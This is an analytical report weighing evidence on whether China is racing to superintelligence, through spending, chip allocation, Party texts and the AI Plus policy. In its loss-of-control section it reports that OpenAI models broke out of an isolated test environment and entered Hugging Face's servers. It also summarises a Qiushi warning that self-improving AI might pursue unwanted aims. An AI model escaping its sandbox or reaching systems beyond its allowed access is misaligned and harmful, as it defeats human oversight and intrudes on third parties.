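# Is China in an all-in race to superintelligence? The evidence from its AI policy, spending and computing power

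## What would an all-in race to superintelligence look like?

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many American officials, executives and analysts have described the two countries as rivals in a race. The strongest version of this claim is that the Chinese state is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, before the United States can, and that the winner will be able to dominate the loser. Much of what China's government visibly does looks different from this, such as setting targets for using AI across the economy. To judge the strong claim, we first need to know what evidence we would expect to see if it were true.

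### Terms and actors

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Definitions vary, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the most competent humans on most tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as systems that could automate most of what people do, and superintelligence as AI that beats the brightest minds in every field, or even humanity's combined intelligence. Writers on the race often switch between the two terms because many expect AGI to take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence.

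Building such systems takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train a model and then run it for users. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips. A training cluster is a large set of these chips, linked closely enough to train one model together. Chips scattered across fifty small data centres cannot easily do the work of the same number in one place. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time. American export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

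In this debate, "China" can mean at least three kinds of actor. The central leadership, meaning the top bodies of the Communist Party and the State Council (the cabinet), sets national goals. Provincial and city governments have their own budgets and compete with each other for investment. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba employ the researchers and train the models. In April 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China is racing to AGI, and concluded that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists". Some founders dream of AGI, policymakers want practical results, and investors waver. A founder's speech is therefore poor evidence of what the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, has decided, and a city's subsidy scheme may be poor evidence of what either the founder or the Politburo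 intends.

### The Manhattan Project as a benchmark

Americans who want a national AGI effort usually cite the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. It is a useful benchmark because its surviving accounts and personnel records show what a government does when it puts one technical goal ahead of others.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The first official estimate had been about $148 million. In its peak year the project took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). A note in the study gives that year as 1946, but this looks like a mistake, because monthly figures show spending of $939 million in 1944, over two-fifths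 of the total, and $281 million in 1946. A reader posted those figures, taken from a standard history of the project, beneath an article by the historian Alex Wellerstein.

Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) traces the growth of the project's workforce. In late 1942 the bomb existed mostly on paper, but by mid-1944 the project had 125,310 people at work. Many more worked on it over time, because workers left constantly (about a fifth of the construction force at the Hanford site in an average month) and had to be replaced. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in every 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

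How the Manhattan Project spent its money matters as much as how much it spent. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945. About 80 per cent went to plants that made the nuclear material, chiefly at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory where the famous physicists worked. Wellerstein argues that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one, and that Germany came nowhere near a weapon because it never reached the industrial stage, although its physicists were not very far behind. The parallel with AI is imperfect, but frontier AI also depends on large industrial inputs, so the first places to look for an all-in effort are chips, data centres and power supply, ahead of the number of scientists or what officials say in speeches.

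The Manhattan Project had a simple chain of command. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, and the Army Corps of Engineers ran the work under one officer, General Leslie Groves. To keep the project secret, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders agreed to nearly unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project. The goal was a working bomb, and the project's leaders could tell whether they had achieved it.

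A second American programme, Apollo, suggests that an all-in race requires heavy spending and one clear goal, but not secrecy or military control. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo also peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP and took a larger share of federal spending, 2.2 per cent. Its goal was to land astronauts on the Moon, and NASA, a civilian agency, pursued it in public, with the launches on television.

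### Where the claim that China is racing comes from

The best-known statement of the race view is *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological edge of the American-led coalition that destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting in the 1991 Gulf War. He also argues that China has a clear way to compete, by building more power plants and data centres than the United States and stealing the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories.

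Aschenbrenner's essay forecasts that China will race, though readers often remember it as a report that China already is. He writes of what will happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", and says that American companies had so far made a much bigger bet on AI than anyone in China. He also says that he does not know the Party's intentions. He advises planning on the assumption that a full Chinese effort will come, which may be prudent but is not evidence that the effort exists.

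Five months later the idea reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security side of economic relations with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the top priority under defence procurement rules, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners approved the report, and in February 2025 two of them were still arguing for the program in an interview with Axios (2025).

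The commission's definition of AGI begins with systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and ends with systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The report's introduction describes a Chinese strategy of heavy subsidies for a list of industries, including AI, semiconductors, aviation, batteries and robotics. That is a serious industrial policy, but unlike the Manhattan Project, it has several goals.

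AI companies took up the theme when the White House asked for comments on a national AI plan. Anthropic and Google were among the respondents, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. OpenAI (2025) put it most plainly, describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" in its submission of 13 March. In the same document, the company asked for relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted material, and help with infrastructure. It cited DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that the American lead was narrow. R1 is evidence of what Chinese companies can do, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese state intends. In October 2025, OpenAI repeated the 2030 date in a second submission, this time to argue for more electricity, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States.

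The date probably comes from a goal the State Council set in 2017, recounted by ChinaTalk, to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The goal shows a real ambition to lead, but it predates ChatGPT by five years. The newsletter's sceptic argues that in that period Beijing cared most about facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation.

Several scholars conclude that the race story is largely an American product. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, argue that the contest for AGI is at present between American companies, which invoke a Chinese rival to win policy favours. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The point about motive is fair, but a company can profit from a true claim, and these scholars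 have their own policy to promote, cooperation with China on safety. Settling the matter requires evidence from China.

### Does the United States have such a programme?

On the public evidence, the United States does not have a Manhattan Project for AGI. The closest thing in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research using federal data and supercomputers. It does not set AGI as a goal or put the leading AI companies under a single command.

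Other American behaviour fits badly with an all-in race. Rendall and colleagues observed in October 2026 that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and that neither country showed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States does have companies that openly aim at AGI and spend enormous private sums on data centres.

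American companies reached the frontier without a Manhattan Project, so the lack of one in China would not prove that Chinese companies are uninterested in AGI or unable to reach it. It would count against the narrower claim that the Chinese state is in an all-in race to superintelligence.

### Rivalry and racing

An all-in race is a state-led effort to reach superintelligence first that takes priority over other aims and concentrates money, chips and talent on that goal. This is narrower than the competition in AI between China and the United States, which nobody disputes. Their companies compete for customers and researchers, their governments compete over chips and technical standards, and both militaries want the technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who reject the idea that the two countries are in a race, call this kind of competition inevitable for now.

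*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if the goal of reaching AGI before others primarily drives its decisions about frontier AI. The paper adds that a race needs a finish line. There is no "GDP race", because no level of GDP ends the competition and a country in second place can keep growing. AGI could be a finish line only if reaching it first gave the winner lasting power to dominate everyone else.

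Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the leader in AI could overpower its rivals. In this view, AI systems first become able to do most AI research, so even a small lead starts to widen by itself. The leader then uses those systems to develop military technology. Finally, it can disable its rivals' defences, perhaps including their nuclear forces, with little harm to itself. A government that accepts all three steps has reason to sacrifice a great deal to be first, while one that doubts the first step, and expects AI to change the economy as earlier technologies did, has reason to worry more about how widely factories, hospitals and offices use it. Because these beliefs lead to different policies, outsiders can infer something about a government's beliefs from its policies.

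The Congressional Research Service study includes a large programme that was not a crash programme, American federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil embargo. This research cost $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 prices, more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project, but it never took more than 0.1 per cent of GDP in a year. It pursued several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it had to produce things that private buyers wanted, whereas the government itself was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing. Energy mattered a great deal to Washington in those years, but the government was not in a race, and a large total for "AI" in a Chinese budget could likewise be for a programme of this type.

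### Six signs

The benchmark suggests six things to look for.

| Sign | Would count for an all-in race | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal and expected date | Leaders name AGI or superintelligence as a national objective and plan around a date | Targets concern the use of AI, or list AI among many technologies, with no date for AGI |
| Central command | One body can direct money, chips and staff across ministries, provinces and companies | Ministries, provinces and companies run separate and sometimes competing projects |
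| Share of resources | State-directed spending on frontier models approaches 0.4 per cent of GDP in a year | Money spreads thinly over applications, robots, chips and other industries |
| Concentration of chips | The state pools scarce chips in a few very large training clusters | Chips sit in many small data centres, or mostly run existing models |
| Secrecy | Leading researchers stop publishing and the best models disappear from view | Companies publish their methods and release their models |
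| Sacrifice of other aims | The state lets safety, political control or other industries suffer for the sake of speed | Regulators slow AI down and other priorities keep their claims on money and chips |

These signs differ in strength. Official statements are weaker evidence because a government may exaggerate its ambitions to impress investors or play them down to avoid alarming a rival. Spending and the allocation of chips deserve more weight because money and chips committed to one effort can't be used for another. A race doesn't need to show all six signs, since Apollo was an all-out effort without being secret. But it is much harder to imagine an all-in race to superintelligence without a large share of resources or a concentration of chips.

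The date matters because almost any government can endorse AGI as a distant hope. ChinaTalk reserves the label "AGI-pilled" for people who think AGI is likely within years rather than decades, since that belief justifies huge investment now. This belief is hard to identify in Chinese documents because their usual term for AGI can also mean just "general-purpose AI".

China has put technical projects under central command before. The state drive it calls "Two bombs, one satellite" produced the country's nuclear weapons and its first satellite, and officials speak of a "whole-nation system" (举国体制) for mobilising the state, firms and laboratories behind one technical goal. If the leadership wanted a Manhattan Project for AI, it would already have a model to follow. A coordinating committee would be weak evidence of an all-in race unless it could also take chips from one company or province and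 give them to another.

For the resource test, 0.4 per cent of China's official 2024 GDP of about 135 trillion yuan would be some 540 billion yuan, or around $75 billion, in a single year. This is a rough guide to scale, not a threshold, since superintelligence might cost more or less than an atomic bomb. Which spending is counted matters more than the exact total. The total should include spending on training frontier models and on the chips and power they need. It should mostly exclude a fund for "AI and robotics" unless the fund's managers can show where the money went.

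Chips are probably the most informative of the six, because export controls make good ones scarce in China. A government short of chips and desperate to be first would have strong reason to pool them, even if that left fewer for other users. But scarcity might also keep the largest clusters small even if Beijing wanted bigger ones, so how China allocates the chips it has is better evidence than the size of its clusters.

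Secrecy is the weakest sign when taken alone. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, count against the race thesis, since a country that wanted sole possession of a decisive weapon would be unlikely to give away the steps towards it. But a company can release one model and keep a better one, and a secret programme would leave few documents. Its physical infrastructure would be harder to hide. According to figures that Wellerstein cites, the Manhattan Project used about 0.9 per cent of America's electricity, and a modern equivalent would also need buildings, power lines and many chips.

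Being "all-in" most nearly means sacrificing other goals to win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive two priorities from the race view, which are to avoid any rule that slows one's own frontier development and to slow down one's competitors. They argue that racing involves giving up some safety for speed. In China, it would also mean giving up the Party's control over what chatbots may say, the chips and electricity that other industries want, and perhaps the jobs that rapid automation would put at risk. The commission's DX rating is an example of such a choice, since it would have legally moved other customers down the queue.

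## What have China's leaders said about general AI?

The first sign of an all-in race would be a stated goal with an expected date. China's leaders have published a good deal about AI since 2017, and a few of their most authoritative texts mention general AI. Some analysts conclude from these texts that the state has made AGI a central aim, while others conclude that it mentions general AI occasionally but focuses mostly on factories. Part of the disagreement is about how to translate one term.

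### Two meanings of 通用人工智能

The Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng). 通用 means "general" or "for general use", and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". Chinese researchers use the term for AGI, but it can also mean AI that handles many kinds of task rather than only one, such as recognising faces. In this weaker sense, ChatGPT was already 通用人工智能 when it came out. A translator who always writes "AGI" can therefore make a sentence about chatbots read as if it were about machines that rival people.

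The Politburo first used the term in April 2023. According to ChinaTalk, an opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, referred to the meeting a couple of months later and explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI. It used "general-purpose AI" to mean systems that can do several kinds of task, and described the technology as being in its "early stages". The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate gives this piece a lot of weight, because Party media often clarify major announcements after the leadership makes them. The believer replies that almost everyone discussing AI in spring 2023 was discussing human-level AI, so the Politburo can hardly have missed the stronger meaning. Both may be right, since a vague term lets drafters cover today's chatbots and whatever comes after them.

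The gloss is more than three years old, and usage in state media has shifted since. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed a conversation about superintelligence between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Peng and Zeng (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), defines AGI as AI near or at human level and treats superintelligence as something beyond it. That July, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, ran an article on who should take the blame if AI escapes control. In it, Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, reports Elon Musk's view that humans may lose control of AI once 通用人工智能 arrives. That view would make little sense if the term meant a chatbot. A central document from 2026 is therefore more likely than one from 2023 to use the term in the strong sense,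 though the reader still has to check each case.

### How analysts weigh a Party text

The weight of a Chinese policy statement depends first on the rank of its source. The Politburo meets in private and then issues a readout, an official summary that officials throughout the country study for instructions. State Council documents assign tasks to ministries and provinces. An article in *Qiushi* or the *People's Daily* can explain a decision or test an argument, but it does not by itself oblige a ministry to do anything. An article in these publications under Xi Jinping's name is close to an instruction, while one by a professor may be only the professor's opinion.

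Analysts also look at where a phrase appears and how much space it gets. Officials learn what to concentrate on from the headline of a readout, whereas the last item in a long list may be there because one ministry or one scientist asked for it.

The most useful test of the leaders' statements is whether funding and ministry plans follow. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made general AI a focus of a new funding round. According to ChinaTalk, the projects in that round were meant to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, by 2025. American companies were then building clusters about a hundred times that size. The ministry also grouped general AI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. Ministry officials apparently took the Politburo's statement as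 a call to support one more promising technology.

### The central texts from 2017 to 2026

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan mentioned general AI in July 2017, five years before ChatGPT, in the phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the most forceful case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. It quotes the phrase as proof that general intelligence was a core research target from the start. But the plan lists it last among research topics on learning from big data, as a mathematical problem with no deadline.

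Jamestown, an American research organisation, also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力) and describes this as a commitment to "generalizable intelligence". In machine learning, however, generalisation ordinarily means a system's ability to perform well on examples that were not in its training data, which a face-recognition system needs as much as a chatbot does. ChinaTalk's sceptic says the government also spent little, putting about $300 million into its AI "megaproject", which ended up paying for dozens of small research projects.

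In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, a meeting where an expert usually briefs the leadership before Xi speaks. He urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" of AI's frontiers (勇闯人工智能科技前沿的“无人区”) and called AI a "key strategic lever" (重要战略抓手) for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. The speech shows that Xi cared about leading in basic research well before ChatGPT. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term for general AI, but maintains that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". That is a guess about what Xi had in mind, because "uncharted zones" could mean AGI, better chips or a new theory of learning.

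The clearest high-level use of the term "general AI" is in the readout of the April 2023 Politburo meeting. It said officials should attach importance to developing general AI, foster an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to guarding against risks (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). The statement matters because no Party body that meets regularly ranks much higher than the Politburo. But it is a single sentence in the readout of a meeting on the economy, just after one about electric vehicles and charging points. The drafters used the same verb, "attach importance to", for the technology and for its risks. Jamestown leaves this meeting out of its history.

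Two years later, in April 2025, Xi held a second study session on AI. DeepSeek had released its R1 model three months earlier, and Chinese confidence was high. Xi spoke of the need to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Jamestown translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The word "decisive" is not in the Chinese. 先机 means an early opening or head start, and Jamestown itself later translates the phrase as gaining "the upper hand". Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and for hardware and software that China controls itself. Jamestown reads the session as a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon", but none of the phrases it quotes from Xi mentions general AI. It also omits an instruction to officials to emphasise application (突出应用导向), which was in the headline of the official report and so should count for more than anything Xi may have implied.

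Xi returned to emerging technology on 30 January 2026, at a session on "future industries" as a whole. In his speech, later published as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi 2026), he told investors to "invest early, invest small" and described a healthy industry as a hundred boats racing each other. A government about to put one AI project ahead of everything else would be unlikely to encourage this. Someone arguing that China is in an all-in race could cite another passage, in which Xi warned against policy coming from too many departments and against scattered effort (政出多门、力量分散), and called for stronger central leadership. He also listed technology slipping out of control (技术失控) among the new risks to prepare for.

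In March 2026 general AI (通用人工智能) entered the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities up to 2030. The plan says China will "explore development paths" for it. This gives the term more prominence than it had in 2017, when it was a topic for theorists, or in 2023, when it was a remark in an economic review. Ministries and provinces write their own plans to match the national one, so they can now cite the plan when they ask for money for general AI.

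The wording is still cautious. "Explore" does not commit anyone to a result, and the sentence sets no date for China to achieve general AI. The word "paths" also implies that the drafters do not consider the route settled. Beijing's city government had used almost the same words in May 2023, when it promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径), meaning approaches such as robots that learn through physical interaction and systems modelled on the brain.

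Other parts of the plan suggest that its drafters do not expect AGI soon. A passage quoted by Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, lists China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial base and many places to apply the technology. It also promises to expand AI Plus, the national effort to put AI to use across the economy. Qiushi's website, in *让人工智能技术潜力更好转化为生产率增长* (2026), quotes the plan's aims of strengthening AI's ability to create jobs and having wages rise in step with productivity. These would be strange aims for planners who thought that AI would be able to do nearly all cognitive work by 2030. This is only indirect evidence, however, because governments do write targets that they later miss.

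### Two readings of the same documents

Jamestown's main argument, which does not depend on any single phrase, is that Beijing's strategy combines frontier research with widespread use of AI, and that each supports the other. Using AI in factories and offices brings growth, which helps the Party justify its rule, and gives companies something to sell. Breakthroughs at the frontier give China control over the technology and a path to AGI. On this view, AI Plus does not prove that Beijing is uninterested in AGI, because its strategy includes both.

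This argument is logically sound. A company whose model has many paying users can afford to train a better one, and OpenAI, which openly aims at AGI, also sells its models to businesses. So a policy focused on applications doesn't by itself show that China's leaders are indifferent to AGI, and the sceptics need more evidence than officials' frequent talk about manufacturing.

Jamestown's best evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city government, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision expert who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is AGI in the strong sense. Parts of the Chinese state were therefore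 funding AGI research more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and before most American politicians had heard of AGI.

Other items on Jamestown's list are weaker evidence, because Jamestown treats every official use of 通用 as a reference to AGI. In December 2023, Anhui province co-hosted a national competition for "general AI innovation applications", with more than 300 teams. Some winners could get subsidies worth millions if they set up in the province. The competition looks aimed at producing useful software and attracting local investment. The same term is used for both the competition and the Beijing institute, but they are not obviously steps in one programme.

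Jamestown also reads AGI into the national documents of 2025. At a meeting in June, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). This phrase distinguishes models for many purposes from models for a single industry, such as steelmaking, as the *People's Daily* had done in 2023. Jamestown concludes from the meeting that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". The passages it quotes from the State Council's AI Plus document of August 2025 concern AI agents, models for science and "AI-native enterprises" (智能原生企业). Jamestown writes that the State Council had "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but in the next sentence it calls the capabilities in the document "AGI-adjacent", a weaker description that fits the quoted passages better.

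Jamestown also mistakenly writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, although it has just quoted the 2017 plan using it. The error matters because the article describes a steady move from an unspoken aim to an explicit one. The term appeared in 2017, was absent from Xi's remarks in 2018, came back in 2023, was absent from the phrases Jamestown quotes from 2025, and returned in 2026.

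ChinaTalk's sceptic looks at what officials did after each signal. After DeepSeek became famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report for 2025. The report mentioned wide use of large models, AI-enabled phones and computers, and the AI Plus initiative, which had been in the previous year's report. If Liang had asked for a national AGI effort, the report did not include one. The sceptic also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, as saying that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". Baidu had a chatbot ready in March 2023 but waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it. ChinaTalk notes that Xi likes to recall the mobilisation behind China's nuclear weapons and first satellite, but has not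 applied that model to AGI.

The believer in the debate can answer some of this evidence. Ding's remark may have been diplomacy, since a country that was racing would not want to alarm its rival. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving "from weak AI to strong AI" and called the technology a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Gao is well placed to influence the leadership, but his laboratory benefits if leaders accept his view.

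ChinaTalk judged the sceptic the winner because it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI within years. But looking for that evidence in a single newspaper article would be futile, and the sceptic overreaches here too.

The sceptic jokes that nobody in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, is "feeling the AGI", based largely on the 2023 opinion piece about the term's meaning. That piece can't show what two dozen Politburo members privately expect. The debate also dates from early 2025, so it does not cover the Five-Year Plan.

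A third reading, which avoids some of these difficulties, is that Xi has enormous hopes for AI but doesn't think one machine will settle the contest between nations. The translator's introduction to an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng (Di, in *China's AI Strategy*) describes the leadership as pragmatic and says it prefers to adopt AI for specific uses. Yet it also attributes to Xi a "messianic belief" that AI can fix all the country's problems. This reading would explain both the grand language in Xi's speeches and the ordinary targets in the plans.

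Two articles from 2026 fit this reading. In May, *Qiushi* published Yu Xiaohui's essay on the AI frontier and the competition around it, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu 2026). Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, so his views carry more official weight than an ordinary academic's. He opens with Xi's two Politburo sessions on AI and repeats Xi's 2018 statement that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. The prize in that statement is the opportunity offered by a new technological and industrial revolution, which China could miss but which no country wins outright by finishing first.

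Yang's article appeared in June in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*. Yang argues that people do not really want AI to be another "mind" (心智) independent of humans, and describes it as a new tool of production. He admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. He says the "whole-nation system" can support long, risky basic research and prevent wasteful duplication. He thinks global competition is shifting from model size to practical use, where he sees China as strong. Jamestown takes the phrase "whole-nation system" as a sign of an AGI drive, but Yang uses it while arguing for an application-led path.

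### Loss of control and the "intelligence explosion"

In 2026, China's leaders began to speak more openly about losing control of AI. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said that AI should run "both fast and steady" (既跑得快又跑得稳) and must always remain under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Two days later, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, explained that AI would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. Its examples of speed were home-grown technology, industrial strength and robots on production lines.

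Zhong's article appeared on the same website a week after Xi's speech. It was prompted by an accident in the United States, in which OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment during a security test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong accepted that loss of control is a real risk and blamed American policy for leaving too much to the market. But he wrote that governments should develop AI and speed up their regulation at the same time, and that refusing to develop it was certainly not the answer.

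Beijing took a similar line in September, when the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower pace. The government dismissed the calls as "fear-mongering" in a three-sentence statement (Wilkins, 2026, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*). That same week, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (The News International, 2026) summarises his concern as an immediate risk to political stability and the Party's hold on power. A columnist in The Straits Times concluded that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). This concern gives the leadership a reason to control AI, but mainly how people use it.

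The most striking text is a warning about an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) that *Qiushi* published on 16 November 2026. The term refers to the idea that AI could start improving itself and quickly become far more capable. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), the article warned that such an AI might come to pursue aims that people neither expected nor wanted, and so endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, said that no Chinese outlet of such standing had used stronger words about existential risk. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, but the reference to human survival is hard to interpret more mildly.

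The article did not call for slower AI development. It also lacked the authority of a statement by Xi, whose own article in the issue of that date was about cooperation in the Asia-Pacific, according to Xinhua's *第22期《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章* (2026). Some readers interpret the warning as the journal's view, not a change of policy. That seems the safer interpretation for now, since a Politburo decision would normally appear in later readouts and ministry plans.

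Even so, the article makes it harder to claim that the idea of superintelligence has not reached the Party elite, as the sceptics assume. ChinaTalk's believer had argued that people who worry about extinction must first believe that extremely powerful AI is possible, and by late 2026 somebody with access to the Party's leading theory journal evidently believed it was. The article is much weaker evidence of a race, because a government that thinks superintelligence might kill everyone has a reason to hold back as well as a reason to build it before its rival does.

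Party outlets have published differing views on this. Two days before the warning, *Qiushi*'s website had carried the article on productivity, which argued that AI's economic value will depend less and less on how fast its capabilities improve, and more on how far firms turn those capabilities into higher output. Zeng, the researcher in the *People's Daily* conversation, leans towards caution rather than racing, and China Daily gave the English version the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". However, he is a scientist with a long-standing interest in AI safety, and the newspaper did not present his view as policy.

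The official response to the danger so far resembles ordinary regulation. On 1 December, the *People's Daily* published an article by Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences (Zhang (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*). Zhang repeated Xi's words about human control and listed loss of control over AI systems alongside chatbot errors, deepfakes and misuse of data. He asked for close monitoring, audit trails and human backup for high-risk systems, with lighter rules for the rest. He proposed no limit on how capable a model may become.

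## What does the AI Plus policy tell officials and firms to do?

The AI Plus policy assigns work, while speeches and journal articles only give some idea of what China's leaders think about AI. The name copies "Internet Plus", a 2015 campaign, and means AI plus some sector, such as manufacturing or healthcare. In August 2025 the State Council turned the slogan into instructions with target dates.

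### What the State Council asked for

The instructions are in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a type of document that Chinese officials call "opinions". The State Council addressed it to every ministry and provincial government. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It also includes a paragraph on philosophy. In industry, the State Council wants AI used in design, pilot testing, production, service and operations. For people's livelihoods, it wants AI to provide virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis and companionship for the elderly.

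The policy's two numerical targets are for adoption. The "penetration rate" (普及率) of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications" (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用) should pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. The goal for 2035 has no number. By then, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society", to support the Party's older aim of basically achieving socialist modernisation in that year.

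The State Council does not say whether the percentages refer to people, households or firms. The usual English translation also drops the words "and other applications", which makes the target look more precise than it is. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, asked several people whether the rates apply to the six fields or to the whole economy, and got different answers. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he describes the targets as close to impossible and "more gestural than actual".

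American accounts often describe a bigger target than the one in the policy text. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the goal as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy, as does the title of *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025). But the State Council's examples of smart terminals include AI phones, computers, connected cars and wearables. If nine in ten Chinese people owned a phone with an AI assistant, Beijing could perhaps declare the 2030 target met even if most factories still used very little AI.

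### What the opinions leave out

In the opinions, the State Council asks for more fiscal support and "patient capital", but it does not say how much should be spent or who should pay.

The opinions also name no single body that must deliver the result. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, "shall strengthen overall coordination", and Sheehan writes that it drafted the text. But the opinions tell all regions and departments to adapt the policy to local conditions, and they do not give the NDRC power to move money or chips between ministries, which leaves it in a much weaker position than General Groves had in the Manhattan Project.

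The third omission is a capability goal. The opinions set dates for adoption, but they set no level of ability for Chinese models to reach and no date for reaching it. The State Council does ask for better models, including work on basic theory, new model architectures, more efficient training, and breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A country racing to superintelligence would need all of these, so the requests are some evidence of ambition at the frontier.

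Sheehan finds no mention of AGI as the driver of the changes and relatively little about frontier development. He accepts that the focus on applications could hide an AGI programme. Still, he expects AI Plus to be the Party's largest effort to mobilise scarce money, chips, talent and official attention, and thinks its direction probably reflects the Party's priorities.

In the opinions, the State Council tells officials to steer innovation towards areas that can create many jobs, to soften AI's effect on employment. That instruction is especially hard to reconcile with an all-in race. Sheehan had not seen such a high-ranking Chinese document address unemployment from AI so directly. Before the opinions came out, taxi drivers in Wuhan had protested against Baidu's driverless cars.

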